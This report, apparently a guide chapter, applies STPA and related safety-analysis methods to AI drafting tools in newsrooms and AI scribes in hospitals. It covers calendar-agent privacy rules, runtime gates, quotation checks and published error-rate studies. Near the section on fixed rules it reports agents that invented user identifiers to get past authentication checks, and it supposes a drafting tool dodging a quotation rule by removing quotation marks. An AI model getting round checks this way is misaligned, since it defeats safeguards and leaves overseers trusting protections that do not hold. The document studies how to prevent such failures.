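Whether an AI assistant controls its users or they control it may depend on the setting. Rismani and colleagues drew the sepsis system in two ways. If doctors are free to disregard the system, the doctor is at the top of the diagram, and the alarm is feedback. The analyst examines two sets of commands: the doctor's orders for blood tests, and the doctor's diagnosis and treatment. If the hospital requires doctors to use the system, it moves above them, and the alarm becomes a command as well. The analyst then has to ask when a missing, false or late alarm would be dangerous,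 and what happens if there are too many alarms.

The illustrative newsroom's checker changes role in the same way, and within the same minute. Its pass mark on an ordinary item is information for the editor, who can disagree, but on a breaking item the pass mark is the last step before release, so the checker in effect decides what to publish. Its role could also change without any change to the software. If management asked editors to justify in writing every draft they rejected after a pass, many would stop rejecting them, and the pass mark would work as an instruction. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists the language model as a controller, alongside the validation software, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call, and so avoids assuming that only people are in charge.

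Whether an action is unsafe can depend more on its social setting than on its technical timing. In one of the text-to-image analyses, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver new filter settings after the product team's deadline, so the product team would launch with old settings meant for another use. This delay would not show up in the software's timing, because it would result from the two teams having different schedules and one having too many requests to review.

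In a newsroom, whether an action is unsafe also depends on the people in the story. Suppose an article names a teenage witness to a shooting in its fourteenth paragraph, and an accurate summary puts her name in the first line. Releasing the summary could put her in danger, though naming her would be harmless if the story were about her winning a swimming race. This action doesn't fit any of the five hazards, since the claim is supported, the context is included and the name is not confidential. According to Leveson and Thomas, an unsafe action that matches no hazard may mean the list is incomplete. The analyst should return to the first step and add a hazard about exposing people to harm.

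Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams of commands and feedback leave out much of how people make decisions together and influence one another. For example, two editors may talk each other into running a doubtful story without either directing the other, and the arrows in a diagram would not show this.

A model can also gain capabilities that its safeguards were not designed to handle. Suppose the newsroom's vendor adds web search to its model. Drafts begin to include background facts that are true but do not appear in the article. The checker flags these facts as unsupported, and the product team lowers the checker's sensitivity to stop the complaints. The checker now also lets through false claims. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken the safeguard.

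*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) concerns the much graver risk of people losing control of advanced AI, but it gives two constraints that also suit a newsroom. First, safeguards must always match what the deployed model can do. Second, if the model's capabilities exceed them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. The newsroom could meet the second constraint by turning web search off until it has a checker that can deal with outside facts. Detecting the mismatch is harder when the vendor makes the change, because the newsroom may not know to look for one.

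*Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025) applies STPA to a related problem, how engineers use language models when they work on safety-critical systems. The researchers, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, identified risks in the tool's behaviour and in how people interact with it. They recommend validation practices and training for engineers, and say that further research must test whether these measures work in practice.

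Their remedies, validating the tool and training its users, would not have prevented the phone notification, which involves neither a model misbehaving nor a user misunderstanding one. Training could help the editor who knows the old model, but only if it continued after each update, because a course taken six months earlier could have taught the editor to look for errors that the new model no longer makes.

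### Outputs that vary from run to run

The drafting tool may write "questioned" on one run and "charged" on the next. An analyst building a fault tree has to estimate how often this happens, whereas one using STPA decides which outputs must never take effect, and in what circumstances. Approving a summary that falsely reports a criminal charge is an unsafe control action, however often the tool produces one.

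This suits a generative component because the analyst doesn't need to predict the wording of the next error. The same constraint covers anything that adds an unsupported accusation, even if no test has produced it.

Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method and distrust probabilities for complex systems. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The case shows that a calculated rate can be badly wrong, but not that all rates are useless. A newsroom that has checked 300 drafts can use the error rate it observed, which is better evidence than a rate calculated for a battery with very little flight time.

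Variation between runs appears again in the fourth step, this time as a cause. If the product team reruns an article after a complaint and gets a sound draft, the team may wrongly decide that the editor introduced the mistake. To prevent this, the newsroom has to keep the original draft.

Rismani and colleagues also warn that a generative system may develop abilities that amount to new control actions. For example, the drafting tool might start adding advice such as "residents should leave the area". The diagram shows the tool as a source of drafts, but readers could act on that sentence as an instruction. An analyst can't test a decision that isn't in the diagram, so somebody has to read a sample of drafts for new kinds of content as well as for errors.

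The main limit of working without probabilities is that STPA can't estimate how often its constraints will be violated. No checker can recognise every unsupported claim, and editors miss some too, so a few forbidden outputs will get past both. Zafar and colleagues conclude that the models' non-determinism requires careful human oversight, but the analysis has found that the editor's approval can itself be unsafe in some circumstances. STPA can explain how that oversight might fail, but the newsroom needs the measurements described in the earlier sections to estimate whether to expect one failure a day or one a year.

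### Ranking the results and deciding when to stop

Leveson and Thomas say stakeholders can rank the losses at the start of STPA, in reply to the common objection that it produces a long list without showing which items matter most. Every unsafe control action leads to a hazard, and every hazard to one or more losses, so both can be ranked by the losses they lead to. Leveson and Thomas object to ranking by likelihood because they have seen people on real projects dismiss hazards as marginal or extremely unlikely despite a reasonable account of how they could happen.

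Their reply works less well for the illustrative newsroom. Of the 13 entries in its table, 12 lead to H1, H2 or H3, and each of those hazards can end in someone's death or injury, the most serious loss on the list. Ranking by loss therefore leaves those 12 entries tied at the top, with only the failure to record the date of a model change below them.

The analyst can get a more useful order by dividing the hazards, which Leveson and Thomas allow as an optional part of the first step. The analyst could split H1 into unsupported safety advice, unsupported allegations about a person, and other unsupported claims, and could split H3 in the same way. The cheese recall would then rank above the false report about the councillor, and both would rank above a wrong date for a village fair. Measured error rates can help to order items of similar severity. Ranking by severity first keeps a rare but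 deadly scenario from dropping down the list, the same precaution recommended in the FMEA section in place of the risk priority number.

The third step is finished when the analyst has applied all four tests to every decision in the diagram, so the other part of the objection, that an analyst never knows when to stop, is only partly right. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but an analyst can still miss unsafe control actions within them. Rismani and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions for only four decisions about preparing training data, an average of more than one for each combination of decision and test, and another analyst might have found more or fewer.

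The fourth step has no such end, since analysts can always think of another reason for a bad decision. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Rismani and colleagues consider it relatively easy to find two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action. The newsroom's 13 entries, which cover only three decisions, would therefore produce between 26 and 65 scenarios.

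Other methods also leave the analyst to decide how much detail is enough. A fault tree requires choosing which causes to leave as basic events, and an FMEA worksheet always has room for another row. STPA at least lets the analyst start with a rough diagram and add detail where it is useful. For a first attempt, Rismani and colleagues suggest three or four controllers and controlled processes, with four or five control actions. They also recommend that several people, preferably with different backgrounds, do the analysis separately and compare their lists. If a reporter and a software engineer each find serious scenarios that the other missed, it is too early to stop.

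A newsroom could also check whether its latest scenarios are still leading to new rules. The editor's outdated knowledge, for example, led to a new rule about announcing model updates. If the next ten scenarios all lead to rules the newsroom already has, an eleventh is unlikely to be worth the time, at least until the model, the staffing or the workflow changes.

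## Turning findings into rules, tests and monitoring

A safety constraint has no effect until a person or a program enforces it. "The current version of the source must support every claim in cleared text" is a good constraint, but software can't apply it directly because that requires judging what counts as support. The newsroom must therefore decide which parts of each constraint a program can check exactly and which need human judgement.

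### A calendar agent that leaks an appointment

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive an enforceable rule from a hazard identified through STPA. Their example is an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change events and send email.

A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for noon the next day. An AI agent points out that the appointment clashes with a work meeting and offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and includes details of the appointment. The user had given permission only to move the meeting. The disclosure happened without an attack on the system or a tool failure.

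The analysis starts with what people value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so another loss is hearing about a change too late. Doshi and colleagues derive a requirement from each:

- **REQ1:** Notification emails include only essential details of the event (time, location, title and description). They leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
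- **REQ2:** Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies everyone else attending.

An agent that never sent email would meet REQ1 and break REQ2, so the newsroom's equivalent of this step should also include requirements to act. But software still can't test for "private" or "promptly". The next step replaces these words with conditions that a program can evaluate:

- **SPEC1:** The details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, and information derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient. Users can confirm privacy labels themselves.
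- **SPEC2:** One email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

SPEC1 only requires the program to check whether the colleague is on the guest list, not to determine whether a medical appointment is sensitive.

The clause about derived information is harder to enforce. The model reads the calendar before it writes the email, so any sentence in the email might derive from the appointment. A program that treated every sentence as derived would block every email, and the agent could never notify anyone. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes.

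They sort rules into four tiers. The last column applies the same tiers to the illustrative newsroom.

| Tier | Calendar agent | Illustrative newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| **Block** | Private data may not go into an email. | Text may not go out before the checker has reported on it. |
| **Require** | The agent emails every attendee after a change. | The publishing system withdraws summaries when someone corrects their article. |
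| **Allow** | The first notification to each attendee needs no confirmation. | A summary that the checker has passed and an editor has approved needs no further permission. |
| **Confirm** | The user decides whether an email may include private information. | An editor decides whether to publish an accusation of crime against a named person. |

Many agents ask the user to confirm each action. Doshi and colleagues reserve confirmation for ambiguous or high-stakes cases, because frequent requests cause the same fatigue as false alarms.

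A separate program has to intercept each tool call and apply the rules, because the model might not follow an instruction in its prompt. That program needs labels showing which data are private. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, makes such labels optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels that state what each tool can do, how confidential the data are and whether the data are trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", which would trigger a request for confirmation.

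### What the formal check guarantees

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Its analyser searches every sequence of steps, up to a fixed limit, for one that breaks a rule. Their model included the tools, messages and labels, and defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool.

Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an external email, but it found no such sequence once the rules were added. It also confirmed that the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants, so the rules were not preventing leaks simply by blocking everything.

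The guarantee holds only up to the search limit. If the analyser tried every sequence of ten steps, it could miss a leak that took eleven. The check also covers a description of the software rather than the software itself, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept tool calls. It assumes correct labels too. If a tool wrongly marked the appointment's title as public, the rules would let the agent send it to anyone.

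SPEC2 has a further problem. Gates allow or block each action before it happens. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that a gate can enforce a rule that something must never happen, provided software can recognise the forbidden sequence, but can't guarantee that a required action will eventually follow. In Ray's example, a confirmation must follow every payment. The gate can't reverse a payment once it has been made, and blocking payments beforehand would stop legitimate ones that would have been confirmed.

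Similarly, a gate could stop the calendar agent from doing anything else until it had sent the emails, but it couldn't make the agent send them. One solution is to hold the calendar change until the emails are ready, then have ordinary software do both together.

### Four rules for the illustrative newsroom

The table follows the same path from hazard to test for four of the newsroom's problems.

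| Hazard | Requirement | Rule | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: unsupported claim | Words in quotation marks are words that somebody used. | Block a summary if a quotation in it does not match the article. | Delete "not" from a real quotation. The software must block the summary. |
| H1, H2: unsupported claim or missing context | The checker examines every text before readers see it. | Block release until the checker has reported on this exact text. | Switch off the checker and submit a breaking item. It must not go out. |
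| H3: uncorrected error | A correction reaches every copy the newsroom controls. | Withdraw an article's summaries when someone corrects it. | Correct a dummy article and inspect every channel. |
| H1, H2: unsupported claim or missing context | A person judges every accusation of crime against a named person. | Send such items to an editor, even if they are breaking news. | Submit breaking items about invented suspects. All must reach the editor. |

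The BBC's February 2025 study found that 13% of the quotations AI assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited, Nieman Lab reported. Software can catch both faults, but the newsroom must first define what counts as a match. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines quotations that models use to support medical claims, accepts three kinds of match. An exact match is identical character for character. A normalised match ignores differences such as capitalisation, extra spaces and quotation mark style. An elided match contains an ellipsis, and the fragments around it appear in the source in the same order.

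The newsroom could accept exact and normalised matches automatically but should send quotations with omitted words to an editor. Suppose the councillor said, "I will resign if the police charge me. They won't, because I did nothing wrong." The quotation "I will resign … because I did nothing wrong" would pass an automatic check, although she never offered to resign for that reason.

Looser matching is riskier still. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that judges whether research papers are original and accepts approximate quotations if a confidence score exceeds 0.6. That may be enough to find a passage in a long paper, but a news quotation can match seven of its eight words and still reverse the speaker's meaning, as when "I did not know about the missing money" loses "not". The system also automatically weakens certain verdicts when it can't verify the quotation behind them, which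 is a better feature to copy.

A quotation can match the article exactly and still mislead. "I took the money" matches an article in which the councillor says, "It is a lie that I took the money." *Attributable by Construction* (2026) makes the same point about summaries of several documents, where finding a quotation in its source does not show that it supports the claim beside it. The rule also misses false quotations that are already in the article, so it would have passed the New York Times's invented Poilievre quotation. The newsroom therefore needs a second version of the rule, which compares quotations in the article with a recording or transcript.

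A failed match with the source doesn't prove that a quotation is false, because quotation marks also enclose book titles and nicknames. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrongly attributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents, recommends letting a fixed checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. The model alone was right about 91 of the 102 claims it accepted. It was right about 51 of the 52 that the fixed checker also accepted, but requiring both to agree left about half the claims the model had accepted in need of further review.

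Before releasing a text, the publishing system must confirm that the checker examined that version and not an earlier draft. It can do this by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes that software calculates from a text and that change if the text does. The checker's report would include one fingerprint for the summary and one for the article. If the drafting tool shortens an approved summary for a phone notification, the fingerprint changes and the system blocks the notification until the checker has examined it. When a reporter updates the article, the old report is no longer valid.

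If the checker crashes, this rule blocks all breaking news from being published. The newsroom could let an editor release items while the checker is down, but it should decide this in advance and write a test for it.

The newsroom must also decide what happens after the checker flags a draft. Sending the draft back to the tool for another attempt gives the tool repeated chances to get an error past the checker. Suppose the tool makes the same mistake about an article every time, and the checker has an independent 40% chance of missing it in each new wording. The chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Ray makes the general point that when blocking changes what an agent does next, error rates measured without the check may not predict what happens with it. A flagged draft should therefore go to a person, and the newsroom should test the whole sequence.

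The publishing system can correct an article and withdraw its summaries in a single operation, so that a news editor can't do one without starting the other and neither step depends on a model. But software can't withdraw a newsletter that has already reached subscribers, and a partner's website may be offline. Holding back the correction until every channel had responded would leave the false article up longer, so the system should correct what it can at once and send the standards editor a list of the rest.

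The rule on accusations depends on software recognising when an item accuses a named person of a crime. A list of words such as "charged" and "fraud" would miss "faces questions over the missing money", and "the mayor's husband" identifies a man without naming him. Ray describes the same weakness in a rule against emailing personal information. A program can enforce that rule perfectly for every message labelled as personal, but the labels can be wrong.

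Suppose, as an invented example, that two of the newsroom's ten daily breaking items accuse a named person, which makes 2,000 in 1,000 days. At the baseline rates, the checker misses an error in 1.2% of them, or 24, and the newsroom publishes all 24. If software recognises 90% of the accusatory items and sends them to an editor who misses 20% of the remaining errors, the newsroom publishes about seven. The software fails to recognise two of those and the editor misses the other four or five, so perfect recognition would help less than better editing.

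### Where fixed rules stop

A fixed rule can control where material goes and the order of events, and it can check whether two strings of text match, but each of these guarantees is narrower than it may seem.

| The rule can guarantee that | It can't guarantee that |
|---|---|
| the newsroom's software never sends a file marked confidential to an outside model. | a reporter never types its contents into a chatbot on a personal phone. |
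| the checker reports before release. | the report is correct. |
| a quotation appears in the article. | the quotation is in context, or the article is true. |

Fairness and emphasis are harder to turn into rules because no single string or order of events defines them. A program could require every housing summary to contain the word "tenant", but a summary could meet that rule and still misrepresent tenants. The monthly comparison of articles and summaries is a better safeguard, even though it finds the problem after publication. If the newsroom can't prevent a hazard outright, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) suggests considering safeguards that make the hazard less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or reduce the loss.

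Even simple text rules miss some cases. Tobitt records that the Telegraph published a chatbot's offer of two extra subheadings in May 2026, and that Marie Claire Australia published a chatbot's comment on its own wording in July. A list of stock phrases might have caught the first but would probably have missed the second, which began, "This version feels a little tighter".

A model can also get around a rule without breaking it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found other unsafe routes after being blocked. It calls runtime rules the most practical of the approaches with demonstrated safety gains, but notes that their guarantees cover only the next step or a few steps. In the newsroom, the drafting tool might respond to blocked quotations by removing the quotation marks, which would turn the false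 statement into a paraphrase that the matching rule doesn't cover. A sudden fall in the number of quotations would be a reason to check for this.

Rules can make a system more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed gates could increase the share of tasks an agent completed, because they stopped actions that would have corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. Blocking an outdated summary could similarly save an editor work, though a rule that often blocked sound drafts would add work.

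### The Washington Post's podcasts

Tests protect nobody if a newsroom releases the product regardless of the results. On 10 December 2025 the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", in which two AI hosts discuss roughly four news stories chosen for each listener. Chappell (2025) reports in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* that one language model turns a story into a script and another vets it for accuracy. A note in the app advises listeners to check the podcast against its source material.

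Within 48 hours, Washington Post staff had found invented and misattributed quotations in the paper's AI-generated podcasts, as well as commentary that presented a source's opinion as the paper's position. Four people described the errors to Semafor (*Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, Tani, 2025). One employee asked in messages what guardrails ensured accuracy (*The Post’s A.I. ‘Disaster’*, Darcy, 2025).

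The newspaper knew before release that the scripts performed badly. *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) describes an internal review in which testers judged whether each script was publishable. In each of three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product team still recommended release, with a label warning of errors, and planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

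These figures are not rates of material error. The testing aimed to collect as many issues as possible, and testers failed scripts when in doubt, so a script could presumably fail for something minor. But even in the best round, most scripts did not make the newsroom's own "publishable" category.

A spokesperson replied that digital products go through research, design, development and a beta stage, that only those that succeed with customers then launch, and that the podcast was "currently in Beta". This process works less well for news than for a new button, because a person misquoted in a podcast never agreed to take part in the test, and a warning to listeners doesn't protect that person's reputation.

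Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* reports that the Post had an internal score covering accuracy and attribution, but that its head of product said the company would judge its AI-personalised podcast by how often people returned and engaged with it. A popular podcast with invented quotations could do well on those measures. The paper was still experimenting with personalised podcasts in May 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026).

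The quotation rule might have caught the invented quotations, but only if it ran on the written script and the script marked where each quotation began and ended. It would not have caught a source's view presented as the paper's own.

A newsroom should write its release criteria before it sees the test results, and apply them to what the audience receives, such as a full episode. If each episode contains four stories and 5% of story scripts are unpublishable, the most a 5% limit would allow, about 19% of episodes will contain at least one bad script (1 − 0.95⁴), assuming the failures are independent.

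The illustrative newsroom might block release if any test summary gives dangerous safety advice or falsely accuses a named person, or if the upper end of the confidence interval for the material error rate is above 5%. The earlier test, with nine errors in 300 drafts, would fail the last criterion because its interval ran up to 5.6%. The criteria should also name the person who can refuse release. If only the product team can decide, the people who set the launch date also judge whether the product is ready.

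### Recording versions and retesting

After a bad summary, an investigator needs to know exactly what produced it. For each item, the newsroom should keep:

- the version of the article, and anything else included in the prompt
- the version of the prompt, the model's full name and its settings
- the original draft, the checker's report, and the checker's own version and threshold
- the editor's changes, and the time of approval
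- every channel that received the text, and the exact wording it received

This record also addresses hazard H5, in which nobody can establish who or what wrote a passage. The original draft matters most, because running the tool again may not reproduce the error. Prompts may contain confidential material, so the newsroom has to restrict who can read the records and decide when to delete them.

Fixed rules and models need different tests after a change. A rule should pass all its tests every time. If the software lets through even one quotation that is missing the word "not" from the original, it has a bug. For a model, the newsroom has to measure the error rate and the checker's miss rate again.

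Hong and colleagues apply STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, and examine what happens when data scientists replace its model or edit its prompt. The scientists might trust a new version's general improvements without checking how it works with the rest of the system. They might also update the model or prompt too late, because they have too much data and no clear priorities. A newsroom can reduce the first risk by running the new model on live articles without publishing its drafts. The risk of late changes is a reason to set a deadline for removing a model that has become less accurate.

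The tool may change without notice, so the newsroom could run the same 50 articles through it every morning and compare the number of blocked quotations, the length of the summaries and the share that the checker flags from day to day. A sudden shift would justify a proper test that day, because these measures alone would not show whether the drafts were worse.

### Corrections and near misses

Published corrections are a slow way to discover that a tool has deteriorated. If readers report one in ten of the illustrative newsroom's published errors, the newsroom issues about three corrections a month at the baseline of 0.97 errors a day. If the draft error rate doubled, it would issue fewer than five a month, and the increase could easily be due to chance.

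Near misses are errors caught before publication. At the baseline, the checker catches 3.6 draft errors a day and the editor another 1.8, or about 38 a week. If the draft error rate doubled, the weekly total would rise to about 76, and the newsroom could see the change within days. To collect this information, the editor only has to choose a reason, such as "wrong name", "too certain" or "missing context", when rewriting a draft.

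A fall in near misses may mean that the drafts have improved or that the editor has stopped opening the articles. The newsroom can tell which by checking a random sample of published summaries, because published errors fall in the first case and rise in the second.

The newsroom should also give a named person time each week to check the monitoring figures, and the authority to suspend the tool. Hong and colleagues first planned to monitor their trail chatbot with a dashboard, then realised that nothing in the plan ensured that an operator would check it regularly, recognise a problem or keep checking despite too many notifications.

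One error can be a sign of others with the same cause. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who wrote a blog about journalism, realised in late 2025 that two of his posts contained quotations that AI had made up. Tobitt reports that Vandermeersch did not correct them. In March 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed unverifiable quotations in 15 of his 53 posts. They came from the same habit of working from AI summaries of reports, so checking his other posts when he discovered the first two errors could have found them months earlier.

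### When to reopen the analysis

Repeating the whole analysis after every small change would take too long. The newsroom can instead decide in advance which events reopen which parts.

| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| The vendor or product team changes the model, prompt or settings. | Error rates, the checker's miss rates and what editors know about the tool |
| The tool gains a new ability, such as web search. | The control structure and every rule that assumes the old abilities |
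| Summaries appear in a new place, such as a smart speaker. | The system boundary, bypass paths and the correction rule |
| Editors get more drafts or less time. | The editor's miss rate and the decisions management makes |
| Staff often override a rule or work around it. | Whether the rule is wrong, and what staff are trying to do |
| An error reaches readers by a route the analysis did not include. | The worksheet and fault tree, and other items that took the same route |
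| Someone suffers a loss that is not on the list. | The losses and hazards, before any of the rules |

An error that the analysis did include may need a different response. If the fault tree predicts one published error a day, one error tomorrow is no reason to redraw it. Three a day for a week would be a reason, because 21 errors in seven days would be extremely unlikely at the predicted rate.

The newsroom also needs a scheduled review, perhaps once a year, because some changes never produce an event that would prompt one. Editors may gradually lose the skill to catch errors, and reporters may adopt new chatbots one at a time. During the review, an analyst can follow a few recent summaries from article to correction and compare what happened with the diagram.

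## Applying the methods in medicine, law and intelligence work

Hospitals, law firms and intelligence agencies can have much the same workflow as the illustrative newsroom. A model produces text, a person is supposed to check it, and someone acts on the result. These settings differ in how much harm an error can do and in what the reviewer can check the text against.

### Why clinical error rates differ so much

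An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record. A wrong note can lead to the wrong treatment, so the most serious loss is a patient's injury or death. The clinician who saw the patient is the main reviewer of the note. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* states that clinicians are professionally responsible for information a scribe collects for them.

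Two studies of AI-written clinical text reported very different error rates, although both tested versions of GPT-4 from June 2023. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) reported rates of 1.47% for fabrication and 3.45% for omission. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains et al., 2025) reported 42% and 47%. Most of the nearly 30-fold gap in fabrication comes from what the researchers counted, so the rates do not show that one tool fabricated nearly 30 times as often as the other.

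| | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Transcripts, mostly of mock consultations | Doctors' notes on real emergency visits |
| Documents checked | 450 notes | 100 summaries |
| Fabrication rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 42% of summaries had at least one |
| Fabrications per document | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Omission rate | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts | 47% of summaries had at least one |
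| Omissions per document | 3.8 | 0.64 |

The per-document figures are each study's error count divided by its number of documents. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if fabrications occurred at random, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put at least one in about 35% of notes (1 − 0.9853²⁹). The two studies therefore found fabrication about equally common. The order reverses for omissions, but a missing sentence is a smaller unit than a missing finding because a patient may need several sentences to describe one symptom.

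The settings also differ. Asgari and colleagues gave the model finished transcripts, so they did not test whether software would mishear a drug name. Williams and colleagues used real records with identifying details removed. In 15 of the 48 fabrications, GPT-4 filled a gap left by that removal, which would not happen in a working hospital. Another 24 were follow-up arrangements or advice that often suited the patient but did not appear in the doctor's note. Excluding these kinds of error raises the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%. Neither study's rates show how many errors would remain after a clinician edited the text.

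The two studies also differed on which errors matter most. In the first, doctors judged that 44% of fabrications could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of omissions. At that study's rate of serious fabrications per note, a doctor who received 30 draft notes a day would have to catch five or six. In the second study, an emergency physician scored omissions as more harmful on average than fabrications, perhaps because many of the fabrications were routine advice. The average harm score for all errors was 0.57 out of 7, but an error that changed a migraine into vertigo "likely due to a stroke" scored 6.

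### Rating the risk of a clinical error

Published FMEA worksheets for clinical language models are hard to find. MEDAI-LLM-SUMM, a proposed reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. The closest published work to an FMEA is perhaps the assessment by Asgari and colleagues, which rates each kind of error by likelihood and severity, as an FMEA does, but not by how easily someone would detect it.

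The likelihood ratings come from counted errors, which is better than guessing. But "medium" covers 10% to 60%, so a change that cut an error from 55% of notes to 12% would not change its rating. The severity scale depends partly on how many patients an error affects, with one death rated "major" and several "catastrophic". This makes sense for software that can repeat a mistake across a whole hospital.

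The same study shows why a plausible improvement needs testing. The researchers tried 18 set-ups, each on 25 consultations. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Compared with an earlier set-up without this step, serious fabrications rose from four to 25 and serious omissions from 24 to 47. Other changes to the prompt helped, and one series of revisions cut serious omissions from 61 to none.

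Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people, but the human figures came from another study. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more fabrications and fewer omissions than the model's. The samples are also small, so although 25 notes contained no serious omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. All the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe, so an independent replication would be valuable.

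### Altered terms and AI judges

A reviewer can't tell from an average error rate which words to check. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) changed words in radiology reports and tested whether summaries for patients changed to match. In one report, they changed "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall to "severe" and "no evidence" of inflammation to "cannot exclude".

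Six models summarised the original and altered versions of 300 reports. GPT-5-mini was the most faithful overall, and it missed these shares of the altered terms:

| Type of term | Changes missed |
|---|---|
| Disease or abnormality | 8% |
| Descriptive words, such as "substantial" | 21% |
| Diagnostic certainty | 22% |
| Anatomy | 24% |

The AI model missed 24 of 46 changes involving the word "suspicious". This pattern supports giving certainty its own branch in a fault tree, as in the split tree for the illustrative newsroom. The percentages are less useful because the researchers made up to 16 changes in a report, some of them medically implausible. Another AI model, GPT-5, also checked the summaries for the changes and may have overlooked some that were there.

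To test GPT-5 as a judge, two radiologists in training rated 105 summaries by the same criteria. Agreement was measured by macro-F1, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.55 with one radiologist and 0.56 with the other, and the radiologists scored 0.53 with each other. GPT-5 therefore agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but their own agreement was low, at only 0.46 on whether a summary contained a fabrication. A hospital that wants to automate this judgement first needs its own staff to agree on what counts as an error.

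Of 100 fabrications that the researchers classified by hand, 45 were recommendations for follow-up that the report did not contain. GPT-4 had made similar additions to the emergency summaries. A reviewer can therefore look for advice that seems routine and check whether anyone gave it.

### Errors that pass from note to note

An error in a medical record can affect every later document that draws on that record. For *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had a model insert an unconfirmed diagnosis into real hospital records, then asked other models to summarise each patient's stay. The main model they tested repeated the inserted diagnosis in 25% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16% when it was one that rarely does. When the model repeated the diagnosis, it almost always described it as possible rather than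 confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

A clinician reviewed 24 of these cases and judged 14 of the insertions unsupported. Seven of the 14 reappeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. A fault tree for a single note would not show an error passing from the note into the summary, just as the newsroom's tree does not show a false summary entering the archive and becoming a source. The hospital could reduce the risk by labelling AI-written passages and requiring a summary to trace each diagnosis to the clinician who made it.

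### Hazard logs and safety cases in England

England has two standards for managing the clinical risks of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a safety case. A hazard log is a running record of what could harm patients and what the organisation is doing about it. A safety case is the argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

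This invented entry shows what a hospital's log might contain for an AI scribe:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient's record wrongly states that they have no allergy to penicillin. |
| Causes | The scribe mishears the patient, the model drops the allergy, or the clinician signs without reading. |
| Possible harm | Another clinician prescribes penicillin and the patient has a severe reaction. |
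| Safeguards | Every note has an allergy line, and the clinician confirms it with the patient. |
| Evidence | In a test with 40 planted allergy errors, clinicians caught 31. |
| Remaining risk | High, because clinicians missed nine of the 40 errors. |
| Next action | The clinical safety officer arranges a comparison with the existing allergy record before the trial continues. |

The "evidence" row matters most because without it, "the clinician checks the note" would look like a strong safeguard. The manufacturer needs a separate log because it controls the model and the microphone software, while the hospital controls how much time clinicians have to read the notes. The safety case must then explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, or why the hospital should not yet use the product.

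The 2018 versions of both standards are still in force, but their legal status is changing. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must currently "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require full compliance, including by IT suppliers. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* already describes the work as "legally required", so a hospital would be unwise to treat it as optional.

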